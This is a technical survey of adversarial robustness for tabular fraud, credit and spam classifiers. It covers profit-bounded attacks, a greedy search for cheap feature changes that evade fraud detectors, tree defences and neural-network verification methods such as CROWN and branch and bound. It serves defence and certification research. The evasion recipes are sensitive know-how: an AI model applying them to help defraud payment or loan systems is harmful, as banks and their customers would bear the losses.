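4. Repeat until there are enough originals, average the classifier's predictions over them, and choose the class with the highest expected utility for the defender.

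In the loan example, suppose the bank has published a cutoff of 633 and thinks a point is equally likely to cost $20 or $30. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly and that everyone who gains from buying points does so. At $30, applicants who show exactly 633 started at one of the 34 scores from 600 to 633, and all of them will repay. At $20, they started at one of the 50 scores from 584 to 633, only 34 of which belong to good borrowers. The probability that an applicant showing 633 will repay is therefore 68/84, or about 81%. An applicant showing 640 has bought no points and will certainly repay.

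Gallego and colleagues illustrate the need for such a defence with a classifier that uses 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. Its accuracy was 69% on untampered programs, 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and 42% when the attacker could change four.

In the Bayesian approach, the defender guesses which attackers are likely instead of assuming a known one, so the method offers no guarantee against an attacker the defender thought impossible. It can also take a lot of computation. With many features, a simulated attack almost never reproduces x′ exactly, so the defender has to accept approximate matches on a few summary statistics. For large neural networks, Gallego and colleagues instead simulate the attacks during training, which makes the method a form of adversarial training that accounts for uncertainty about the attacker.

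The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to model. The attacker acts on a prediction of what the classifier will do, and a sophisticated attacker may expect the defender to have prepared for this. The defender could model that expectation too, and so on indefinitely. Gallego and colleagues stop at one level by assuming that the attacker's predictions are close to the defender's own estimates, with some random variation.

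## A fraud detector trained against a profit-seeking attacker

Gallego and colleagues estimate the attacker's costs and gains when an input arrives. Kireev and colleagues account for them during training instead. They train a neural network on attacked records, as Mądry and colleagues do with images, but limit each attack by money rather than distance.

Every image feature is a pixel's brightness, so one distance can cover them all. A payment or loan record mixes amounts, dates and categories, so "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for it. Kireev and colleagues also allow an altered record's true class to change, as long as the record is possible.

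### From a distance to a budget

The attack keeps the form of the inner maximisation and changes the constraint:

$$\max_{x'\in \mathcal{F}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

Here 𝓕(x) is the set of records the attacker can produce from x, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′, and ε is now an amount of money. Raising a feature can cost more or less than lowering it. An attacker limited in this way is called cost-bounded.

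A fixed budget treats all frauds alike, although a $2,000 payment justifies more spending than a $20 one. The utility-bounded attacker therefore looks at the profit. If g is the gain from a successful attack, the attacker goes ahead only if

$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

where τ is the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile. If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x), with

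$$\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$$

The utility-bounded attacker is then a cost-bounded one with a separate budget for each record.

Consider the linear classifier from the opening section, whose margin 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is 1 at the input (1, 0.5). Suppose class A means "fraud", and each unit of change costs 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Lowering x₁ by 0.5 brings the margin to zero and costs 2.5. Raising x₂ by 1 also brings it to zero and costs 1, which is the cheapest flip. An attack with a gain of 0.8 would lose 0.2, so a rational attacker would not attempt it. An attack with a gain of 1.5 would make a profit of 0.5. If the attacker wants a profit of at least 0.6, the budget for that attack is 0.9, which is less than the flip costs, so the attack fails.

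A budget of ε lowers the margin by at most ε times the largest ratio of weight to cost. The ratios here are 2/5 and 1/1, so the lowest margin is 1 − ε. The feature with weight 2 doesn't affect this minimum because its cost of 5 gives it the smaller ratio, but in the l-infinity ball it accounts for two thirds of the reduction in the margin.

### Searching for an affordable change

No such formula exists for neural networks or for large collections of decision trees, so the attacker has to search. Kireev and colleagues treat the possible records as points in a graph. A line joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the cost of that change. Their attack, Universal Greedy, works as follows:

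1. Start from the original record and list every record that differs from it in one feature.
2. Discard those that exceed the budget.
3. For each of the others, divide the rise in the detector's score for "legitimate" by the cost of the change.
4. Move to the record with the highest ratio, and repeat until the detector lets a record through or no affordable change remains.

Numerical features can take only values on a grid, which keeps the list finite. The attack uses the detector's score but not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

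The search can overpay because it evaluates only one change at a time. Suppose a new device costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a new card type $20. Suppose changing only the device or only the email leaves the score the same, but changing both gets the payment through. Neither change helps on its own, so the greedy attacker buys the card for $20, about 67 times the $0.30 needed. With a budget of $10, the search might miss the attack altogether.

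Such cases are uncommon in the experiments. The greedy search's attacks cost 1.8 times as much, on average over all models, as those from a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack. The median attack cost the same, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. The greedy search succeeded more often, and at a lower cost, than a version of PGD adapted to these records.

### Making the attack fast enough for training

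Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) say in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* that one such search takes 1 to 10 seconds. A single pass over 100,000 records would therefore take between 28 hours and 12 days, and training needs many passes. PGD is much faster, but it needs a continuous set to move through and a quick way to return to that set when a step leaves it.

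Kireev and colleagues therefore relax the threat set. They turn each category into a list of zeros with a single one, so "Android" among three devices becomes (1, 0, 0) and "iPhone" becomes (0, 1, 0). PGD can then move to points in between, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which match no real device. The relaxed cost of a change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, multiplied by the price of the cheapest change to that feature. For a full switch the sum is 2, so the relaxed cost equals the cheapest price, which is never more than the true cost. Numerical features have one price per unit for increases and another for decreases.

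The result is a weighted l1 ball around the encoded record:

$$\tilde B_\varepsilon(x)=\Big\{x+\delta \;:\; \sum_i w_i\,|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Each weight wᵢ is the price per unit of change in δᵢ. In the linear example, the ball with a budget of 1 is 5|δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 1. If a PGD step lands at δ = (−0.3, 0.6), the cost is 2.1, which exceeds the budget. The projection shrinks each change by an amount proportional to its price until the total cost is 1, giving about (−0.09, 0.56). This reduces the more expensive change, δ₁, by more than two thirds and δ₂ by only about 7%.

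Some costs that aren't proportional to the change in a feature can also be handled by rescaling the feature. Kireev and colleagues describe "piggybacking", where someone with a good credit rating shares a credit account for a fee. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's rating halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If the network receives the logarithm of the distance to the maximum instead of the rating, every deal moves that feature by the same amount, and the cost is linear in it.

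For a utility-bounded attacker, training differs only in that each record has its own budget, g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. With the prices above and a τ of $10, a $15 payment has a budget of $5, enough for a new device and email but not a new card, while a $500 payment has a budget of $490, enough for all three. A defender who trains with a fixed budget of $10 never includes a card change in training, so the detector can learn to rely on the card type even for a $500 payment, where a fraudster would spend $20 to change it.

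### The datasets and the simplest defence

Kireev and colleagues set the prices themselves, basing some on estimates of darknet market prices. The table lists their assumptions for each dataset and a network's accuracy without attacks.

| Dataset | Task | What the attacker can change | Gain | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Detect bots among 3,400 accounts | Account activity, such as likes and retweets | Number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
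| IEEECIS | Detect fraud among 600,000 payments | Device ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) | Amount of the payment | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | Predict default among 300,000 loan applicants | 28 of 33 features, from $0.10 for an email detail to $10,000 for a piggybacking deal | Amount of the loan | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The last column is for a network that sees a zero in place of every feature the attacker can change. No attack of the assumed kind can affect it, so a trained defence is useful only if it is more accurate than this network. On TwitterBot, dropping the features solves the problem and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, and Kireev and colleagues trained no defence there. Dropping them lowers accuracy by 7 points on IEEECIS and 12.4 on HomeCredit, where the network is barely better than guessing, which gets 50.1%.

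### Attacks on undefended detectors

On IEEECIS, attackers with a fixed budget could successfully attack TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, on close to 100% of the test records, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against a logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model's accuracy was only 62%. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000.

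These profits count the full payment or loan as the attacker's gain. They leave out the cost of querying the detector and the risk of getting caught, which Kireev and colleagues note an attacker could estimate and subtract from the gain. They are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a fraudster would earn. The success rates depend less on the gains. Averaged over three kinds of detector on IEEECIS, an attacker with $10 succeeded 45.3% of the time. A new card costs more than $10, so these attacks needed only a new device or email and cost at most $0.30.

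The average success rate was 56.6% with a $30 budget and 68.2% with no limit. The 68.2% is probably wrong, because all three changes together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can already afford everything. Slower versions of the search, which kept 10 or 100 candidate records at each step, had success rates of 56.0% and 56.5% with no limit.

### When the defender guesses the attacker right, and wrong

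Training worked well when the defender assumed the right kind of attacker. Against a network trained for a fixed budget, cost-bounded attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than that budget. On HomeCredit, for example, an attacker with $1,000 still made a high profit against a network trained for $10. Utility-bounded training on IEEECIS stopped attackers who wanted at least the profit the defender had assumed, but not those who would accept less. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

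A real defender may not know which kind of attacker to expect. Utility-bounded training also made the networks for both datasets more robust to attackers with a fixed budget. Cost-bounded training was less reliable against profit-seeking attackers. It helped on IEEECIS, but at a budget of $30 the network lost so much accuracy that dropping the three features was the better choice. On HomeCredit it helped little, and at a budget of $4,000 it raised the attacker's average utility above its level against the undefended network.

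Kireev and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the utility-bounded defence, and a fixed budget does leave the largest loans exposed. But their utility figure averages only over successful attacks, so a higher figure doesn't show that the attacker took more money overall. Suppose an undefended network lets through five loans of $100,000 and five of $900,000, and the attacker's costs are negligible. The average profit is $500,000 and the total is $5 million. If training blocks the five small loans, the average rises to $900,000 while the total falls to $4.5 million.

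The comparison at equal accuracy is better evidence. In it, the utility-bounded defence consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than the cost-bounded defence did. Against attackers with a fixed budget, cost-bounded training did better for small budgets and utility-bounded training did better for the largest.

### What the method guarantees

The relaxed cost never exceeds the true cost, so the relaxed set contains every record that the attacker can afford. If a network is correct on the whole relaxed set, no affordable change can fool it. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because higher costs shrink the set. A utility-bounded defender must also set the gain no lower than it really is and τ no higher than the profit that would tempt the attacker, because a gain set too low or a τ set too high would make the budget too small.

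The method does not prove that a trained network is correct on the whole relaxed set. PGD searches the set for a bad point and may miss the worst one. The greedy search used for testing can also miss affordable attacks, so the robustness it measures is an upper bound, as accuracy under attack is for images. Of the detectors in these experiments, only the one that ignores the changeable features has a guarantee. A sound verifier could in principle check a trained network over the relaxed set, and its proof would also cover the real records, but Kireev and colleagues did not try this.

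The relaxation of Kireev and colleagues makes the threat set larger than it needs to be. For example, in the 2023 paper a yahoo.com address costs $0.12 and an earthlink.net address $50, because the second requires a contract with an internet provider. The relaxation would price every change of domain at the cheapest rate, so the network learns not to rely on an earthlink.net address, even though few fraudsters would pay for one. It also allows points that are not mixtures of real categories, such as (1, 0.8, 0), which is fully Android and mostly iPhone.

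Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues assigned a separate cost to each pair of categories and required the entries for each feature to be non-negative and sum to one. After each step, the attack alternately projects the point onto the mixtures of real categories and onto the cost ball until it satisfies both constraints. Networks trained this way were more accurate than those trained with the original method on all three datasets, both on clean data and under attack, with the larger gain on clean data.

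### Testing the assumptions

Kireev and colleagues say their main limitation is that the defender must correctly specify the attacker's aim, costs, budget and gains. Their experiments also assume that costs are additive, that the gain is fixed and that features change independently. The linear example shows what can go wrong with each assumption.

#### Costs that do not add up

A fraudster might buy a bundle, such as a stolen card with a matching email account, for less than the parts would cost separately. Lowering x₁ by 0.25 and raising x₂ by 0.5 also brings the margin from 1 to zero, and costs 1.75 at the separate prices. If someone sells the two changes together for 0.7, the attack with a gain of 0.8 becomes profitable. Reuse also lowers the attacker's cost. A $20 card that works for five payments costs $4 per payment, so a defender who counts the full price each time overestimates the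 cost. If combining changes costs extra, for instance because the combination looks suspicious, adding the separate prices underestimates the cost and the defence is conservative.

#### A gain that the attacker can raise

Suppose x₂ is related to the payment amount, and raising it by one unit adds 0.5 to the gain. The attack with an original gain of 0.8 still costs 1, but it now earns 1.3, for a profit of 0.3. A defender who computed the budget from the original gain would have ruled out this attack.

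Kireev and colleagues tested this on IEEECIS by letting the attacker raise the amount of a payment at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. They report no significant difference, but the test is mild. Because each extra dollar gained costs a dollar, raising the amount can help the attacker only by making the payment look more legitimate. Even so, the results of utility-bounded training became erratic. The trained networks were still more robust than undefended ones, but some trained against weak attackers were more robust than some trained against strong ones. A harder test would let the attacker raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 at no cost.

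#### Features that depend on each other

Kireev and colleagues avoided features with mutual dependencies. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) shows why such dependencies matter, using a detector of phishing websites. An attack that treats the features as independent can produce a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which no real page can match. Including such records in the threat set is safe, but the network loses accuracy defending against attackers who can't exist. The danger comes when one action changes several features at once, because the sum of their separate prices may then exceed what the attacker pays.

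CaFA extracts the rules from the data with an algorithm from database research that looks for combinations of values that almost never occur together. The attack first runs a version of PGD made for tabular data, then uses a logic solver to move the result to the nearest record that obeys the rules. It measures effort by how many features change and how much they change relative to their usual spread, so it needs no prices. Ben-Tov and colleagues count this as an advantage over the monetary costs of Kireev and colleagues, which someone has to set by hand for each application. But without prices, a defender can't tell whether an attack is profitable.

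The rules don't protect a classifier by themselves. An earlier study concluded that obeying such rules made attacks harder, with success rates of at most 60%, but the attack from CaFA reached 87.6% under the same kind of rules. Training only on records that obey extracted rules is also risky, because a fraudster may produce a combination that is possible but missing from the data.

### Decision trees and later benchmarks

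Banks and security companies often use large collections of decision trees, which have no gradients for PGD to follow. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues transfer robustness from a neural network to trees. They train a network in which each category has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust the embeddings using attacked records. They then merge embeddings that lie close together and train ordinary trees on the result. If gmail.com and yahoo.com end up with the same embedding, switching between them doesn't change the trees' output.

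They tested this with the greedy graph search on the datasets IEEECIS, BAF (a million bank account applications) and Credit (simulated card payments). The attacker's budgets were $10, $1 and $100 respectively. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Detector | IEEECIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.6% / 48.0% | 72.3% / 42.8% | 78.0% / 55.2% |
| Random forest, robust embeddings | 81.0% / 81.0% | 65.8% / 65.8% | 73.4% / 66.7% |
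| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 81.2% / 53.9% | 74.1% / 49.2% | 83.1% / 69.9% |
| Boosted trees, robust embeddings | 79.3% / 78.5% | 68.1% / 67.5% | 79.6% / 72.5% |

On IEEECIS the random forest loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy, and the attacks then have no effect. This looks much like dropping the affordable features, except that the forest can still use the domains a fraudster can't afford. The Credit results are less impressive. The boosted trees gain 2.6 points under attack and lose 3.5 without one, so the defence is worthwhile only if a large share of the records are attacks. The paper leaves open what happens when the prices are wrong.

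The datasets in this comparison contain equal numbers of frauds and legitimate records because the researchers discarded most of the legitimate ones. Real frauds are rare, so a detector can be accurate on a balanced set and still be useless in practice. Suppose a detector is right 75.5% of the time on each class, and one payment in 500 is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 payments, it catches about 15 of the 20 frauds and wrongly flags about 2,445 legitimate payments.

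*FraudBench* (2026) raises this problem in its criticism of earlier work. It faults an existing benchmark for ignoring the rarity of fraud, the tree models that companies use, and the unequal abilities of attackers. Most of the other recent benchmarks focus on constraints on which records are possible. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) combines gradient steps with a search to attack neural networks for credit scoring, phishing and botnet detection, and tests ten kinds of attacker. *TabularBench* (2024) compares network designs and defences under such constraints. *TabAttackBench* (2025) mentions attacks with a financial budget but describes the general aim as keeping changes imperceptible.

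### Tree defences with proofs

Trees are hard to train with PGD but easier to analyse than neural networks, because each decision compares one feature with a threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, limit how far an attacker can move each feature, with wide limits where a change is easy and narrow ones where it is hard. The limits can differ by direction. If an attacker can raise a feature by 0.1 and lower it by 0.3, they can move any record between 0.4 and 0.8 across a threshold at 0.5. The training algorithm assigns each such record to whichever side makes the split worse, then chooses the split that is best under these assignments.

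The limits form a box with no total budget. Kireev and colleagues object that this ignores how costs add up. In the linear example, a budget of 1 allows a change of either 0.2 in x₁ or 1 in x₂. A box with those limits allows both changes at once, which lowers the margin to −0.4 instead of 0. The box contains every change the budget allows, so a classifier robust over the box would also be robust under the budget, but it would lose some accuracy.

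For each input, an exact solver can find the smallest weighted change that evades the trained trees and prove that no smaller one does, or show that no evasion exists. This can take up to an hour. Chen and colleagues used the solver on a 25-feature detector of spam links on Twitter. The table shows the average size of these changes, measured as a weighted sum of changes to features scaled from 0 to 1.

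| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| l-infinity, radius 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| l-infinity, radius 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost box with four price levels | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost box with three price levels | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

They emphasise the 10.6-fold rise from 0.010 to 0.106. L-infinity training with radius 0.1 produces a larger rise, but the resulting classifier flags almost 12% of legitimate links. The box's last row is stronger evidence for it, because it beats l-infinity training at radius 0.03 in every column. Widening the box did not reliably help. In one series of five progressively wider boxes, the evasion cost peaked at the second and fell to 0.034 by the fifth.

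Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, keep the attacker's total budget and prove robustness without finding every attack. They describe the attacker by a set of rules, as *Treant* (2019) did to train trees. Each rule specifies which values it applies to, how far it moves a feature and how much of the budget it uses. Their tool, TreeCert, translates the tree and the attacker into one program and computes bounds on the values the program can reach.

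In their example, a record has the values 6 and 8. The tree checks whether the second feature is at most 10, and if so, whether the first is at most 5. The attacker has a budget of 10, and each step can lower the first feature by up to 1 for a cost of 5 or raise the second by up to 1 for a cost of 4. Pushing the second feature above 10 would take three steps and cost 12, so TreeCert rules it out. Lowering the first feature to 5 costs only 5, so TreeCert correctly reports that the record may be misclassified.

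TreeCert can raise false alarms but never misses an attack that the rules allow. Its bounds were close to the true error wherever Calzavara and colleagues could compute that error by enumerating the attacks that matter. On census records, a tree with 14% ordinary error had a true error of 20% at the largest budget in this comparison, and TreeCert certified an error of at most 21%. On house sales the true error was 18% and the bound 19%, and on wines they were 38% and 40%. At a slightly larger budget on the census data, the enumeration ran for more than 12 hours, while TreeCert always finished within an hour.

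The rules and prices in these tests were made up to exercise the tool, and they include unrealistic attacks such as faking the acidity of a wine. The tool handles only single trees, and Calzavara and colleagues left collections of trees to future work. It also uses the same attacker budget for every record, because it analyses the attacker once and reuses the result. To certify a fraud detector against profit-seeking attackers, a defender would have to replace that single budget with a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each payment.

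## Proving robustness with linear bounds on a network

PGD and the greedy search for allowed changes can miss adversarial inputs, so they cannot prove robustness. Verifiers for neural networks cover the whole threat set by computing bounds layer by layer. ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the threat set and off for others make this difficult.

### A network as a list of conditions

To check whether a threat set contains an adversarial input, a verifier writes conditions on the network's input, intermediate values and output. The l-infinity ball gives two linear inequalities for each feature, and each layer gives linear equations for the inputs of its ReLUs. A ReLU with input z and output r adds the condition r = max(0, z). The last condition is that the margin is at most zero. Any values that satisfy all these conditions describe an adversarial input, so the network is robust at the original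 input if no such values exist.

Only the ReLU conditions are not linear. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers deal with them. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and its margin is

$$f(x) = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

where c is a known constant. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs of the two units, and r₁ and r₂ their outputs. The margin is lowest where r₁ + r₂ is highest. With both units on, the sum is 2x₁, and with one unit on it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these can exceed 2, so the network is robust whenever c is above 2. A verifier that can't try every case needs some other way to put an upper limit on r₁ + r₂, and the closer that limit is to 2, the more values of c it can certify.

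Linear programming finds the highest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and solvers can handle very large problems. Bastani and colleagues applied it to robustness in 2016. They fixed every ReLU in the state it has at the original input, which makes the network linear, and searched the part of the threat set where those states hold. This search can find adversarial inputs but proves nothing about the rest of the set. For example, both units are off at the input (−0.5, 0). Where both stay off, r₁ + r₂ is 0, so the search would miss the point (1, 0), where the sum is 2.

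### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard by encoding the logic problem 3-SAT as such a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not d". A fast exact verifier could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does.

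Suppose 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(d − a − b) is 0 when the clause "a or b or not d" is false and 1 when it is true. Adding up one such expression per clause gives the number of true clauses, which shows whether all of them hold. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the encoding needs a second part to rule those out. For an input x from 0 to 1, it requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

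*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing verifiers solved all of them, so even networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles can be easy to check.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest bound records only the lowest and highest values each number in the network can take. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and the sum is at most 4. Computing this bound takes little more work than running the network twice.

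The limit of 4 is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two units share their inputs. The first unit reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = −1. With c = 3.5, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. In a deep network, each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

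### The triangle relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the connection between units and inputs, and gives up the exact shape of the ReLU instead. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The triangle relaxation allows every point between the ReLU's bent graph and the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

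If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the unit is always on or always off, so it needs no relaxation.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each output is at most 0.5z + 1. Adding the two limits gives

$$r_1 + r_2 \le 0.5(x_1+x_2) + 0.5(x_1-x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. With c = 3.5 the margin is now at least 0.5, so the verifier certifies the network. With c = 2.5 the true lowest margin is 0.5, but the bound is −0.5, so the verifier still cannot determine whether the network is robust.

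The triangle also follows from Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver. It gives each undecided unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and adds the constraints r ≤ ua and r ≤ z − l(1 − a). Allowing a to be any number from 0 to 1 turns the exact problem into a linear program, in which the largest possible r for each z lies on the triangle's upper line.

### A bound from the dual

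Solving the linear program for every image and every wrong class is slow. The triangle relaxation also requires bounds l and u on each unit's input, and finding the tightest ones takes two more linear programs per unit. In 2018, Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using the dual, a companion problem in which any allowed choice of variables gives a valid bound. They could therefore use a good choice that is easy to compute instead of finding the best one.

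For a network with one hidden layer, let the margin be a₀ plus the sum of aⱼrⱼ, with z = Wx + b. Each unit gets a dual variable νⱼ:

- If the unit is always on, νⱼ = aⱼ, and if it is always off, νⱼ = 0.
- If the unit is undecided and aⱼ is negative, νⱼ = aⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ), the weight times the slope of the upper line.
- If the unit is undecided and aⱼ is positive, νⱼ = αⱼaⱼ, where αⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1.

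In an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x̂, the margin is then at least

$$a_0 + \nu^\top b + (W^\top\nu)^\top\hat x - \varepsilon\,\|W^\top\nu\|_1 - \sum_{j} \nu_j l_j$$

where the last sum runs over the undecided units with negative aⱼ. The term with ε is the same worst case as for a linear classifier. In the example, both aⱼ are −1, so both νⱼ are −0.5. This makes Wᵀν equal to (−1, 0), and the ε term subtracts 1. Each unit subtracts a further (−0.5)(−2) = 1. The total is c − 3, the same as the linear program gives.

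For deeper networks, the calculation goes backwards through the layers, much like the computation of gradients, so it runs quickly on graphics processors. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports that the amount of computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units until a follow-up method used random projections to make it grow linearly. Wong and Kolter wanted a bound that was fast to compute so that they could use it in training.

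### Backward bound propagation

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, describes the same kind of calculation as repeated substitution, and extends it to activation functions other than ReLU. Suppose the example network feeds its two outputs into a third ReLU, so that the margin is c − ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1). CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Bound the inputs of the first layer. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2.
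2. Bound the input of the third unit, z₃ = r₁ + r₂ − 1, by substituting the lines for r₁ and r₂. The upper lines give x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. The lower line r ≥ 0 gives −1.
3. Start from the margin, c − r₃. Because r₃ has a negative coefficient, replace it with its upper line, (2/3)(z₃ + 1). The margin is then at least c − (2/3)(r₁ + r₂).
4. The coefficients of r₁ and r₂ are also negative, so replace them with their upper lines. The bound becomes c − (2/3)(x₁ + 2).
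5. Take the lowest value over the threat set. It is c − 2, at x₁ = 1.

The true lowest margin is c − 1, so this bound is too low by 1. With interval arithmetic in step 2, the upper limit on z₃ would be 3 instead of 2, the line in step 3 would be steeper, and the final bound would be c − 2.25. Looser limits on the units in the middle of the network loosen the final bound, so most of a verifier's computation goes into those limits, with a separate backward pass for each undecided unit.

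If a unit's coefficient is positive, the verifier needs a lower line, and any line αz with α from 0 to 1 is valid. The slope α can greatly affect the bound. For ReLU(z) − 0.5z with z between −2 and 2, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1, but a slope of 0.5 gives 0, which is exact. CROWN picks each slope by a simple rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The ascent can stop at any time because every choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound.

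### Splitting the undecided units

A verifier that gets no verdict from linear bounds can divide the problem and try again on the parts. This is branch and bound. For c = 2.5, the example needs a limit on r₁ + r₂ below 2.5, and it works out like this:

1. With nothing split, the limit is 3, so there is no verdict.
2. Split the first unit. If it is off, r₁ = 0 and the sum is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which never exceeds 2. This half of the problem is finished.
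3. If it is on, r₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3.
4. Split the second unit in the half that remains. With both units on, the sum is 2x₁, and with only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere.

The verifier examined only three final cases, although two units have four combinations of on and off. In a network with hundreds of undecided units, the method is practical only if it can discard large groups of combinations in this way. The method is complete because the network is linear in each part once every unit is split, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

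When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split their ranges. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero lowers the limit in each half from 3 to 8/3, because the units' ranges shrink. An image with thousands of pixels has too many inputs to split this way.

Each split also restricts which inputs belong to the part, and β-CROWN uses that restriction without a linear-programming solver. Suppose the first unit is off, so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is at most zero, and backward substitution gives the upper limit 2x₁ + x₂. Its highest value is 3, at (1, 1), but the first unit is on at that point. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 never lowers the limit on this part, because x₁ + x₂ is at most zero there, so the limit stays valid. With β = 1 the limit becomes x₁, whose highest value is 1. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

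The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that the network always satisfies but the relaxation may violate. For some small networks, it tightens the range of each unit with α-CROWN and then uses a mixed-integer solver of the kind Tjeng and colleagues used.

### The limit on single-unit relaxations

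In the example, better slopes alone cannot reduce the limit to less than 3. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that treats the units one at a time can be tighter. At x = (1, 0), both units have an input of 1 and a true output of 1, but the triangle allows each an output of up to 1.5.

The output of 1.5 is an average over different inputs. For unit 1, putting three quarters of the weight on z₁ = 2 and the rest on z₁ = −2 gives an average input of 1 and an average output of 1.5. The same weights on z₂ work for unit 2. But z₁ = 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and z₂ = 2 only at (1, −1), so no single mixture of inputs can give both corners three quarters of the weight. A relaxation that considers each unit separately doesn't account for this conflict.

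Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They showed that many published bounds, including those from the dual and from CROWN, belong to one family, in which the linear program with triangles gives the tightest bounds. They then solved that program exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. This closed little of the gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under PGD. Faster or cleverer methods for computing single-unit bounds would therefore not have helped much, and later progress came from splitting units and adding constraints that cover several units.

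### Semidefinite bounds

The two units in the example are also connected by their squares. A ReLU's output is half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value, so

$$r_1 + r_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12\big(|z_1| + |z_2|\big)$$

The sum z₁² + z₂² equals 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, so |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2√2. The sum of the outputs is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which certifies c = 2.5 without any splitting.

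Semidefinite programming finds arguments of this kind automatically. In a second paper from 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang wrote each ReLU as r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0, which is exact but involves products of variables. They put all the products in one matrix M and treated its entries as new variables. A matrix of such products is always positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The relaxation keeps this condition but no longer requires the entries to be products of the same numbers. For the two-unit network, it gives a bound of exactly 1 + √2.

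The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best solvers and hardware cannot handle more than about 10,000 neurons.

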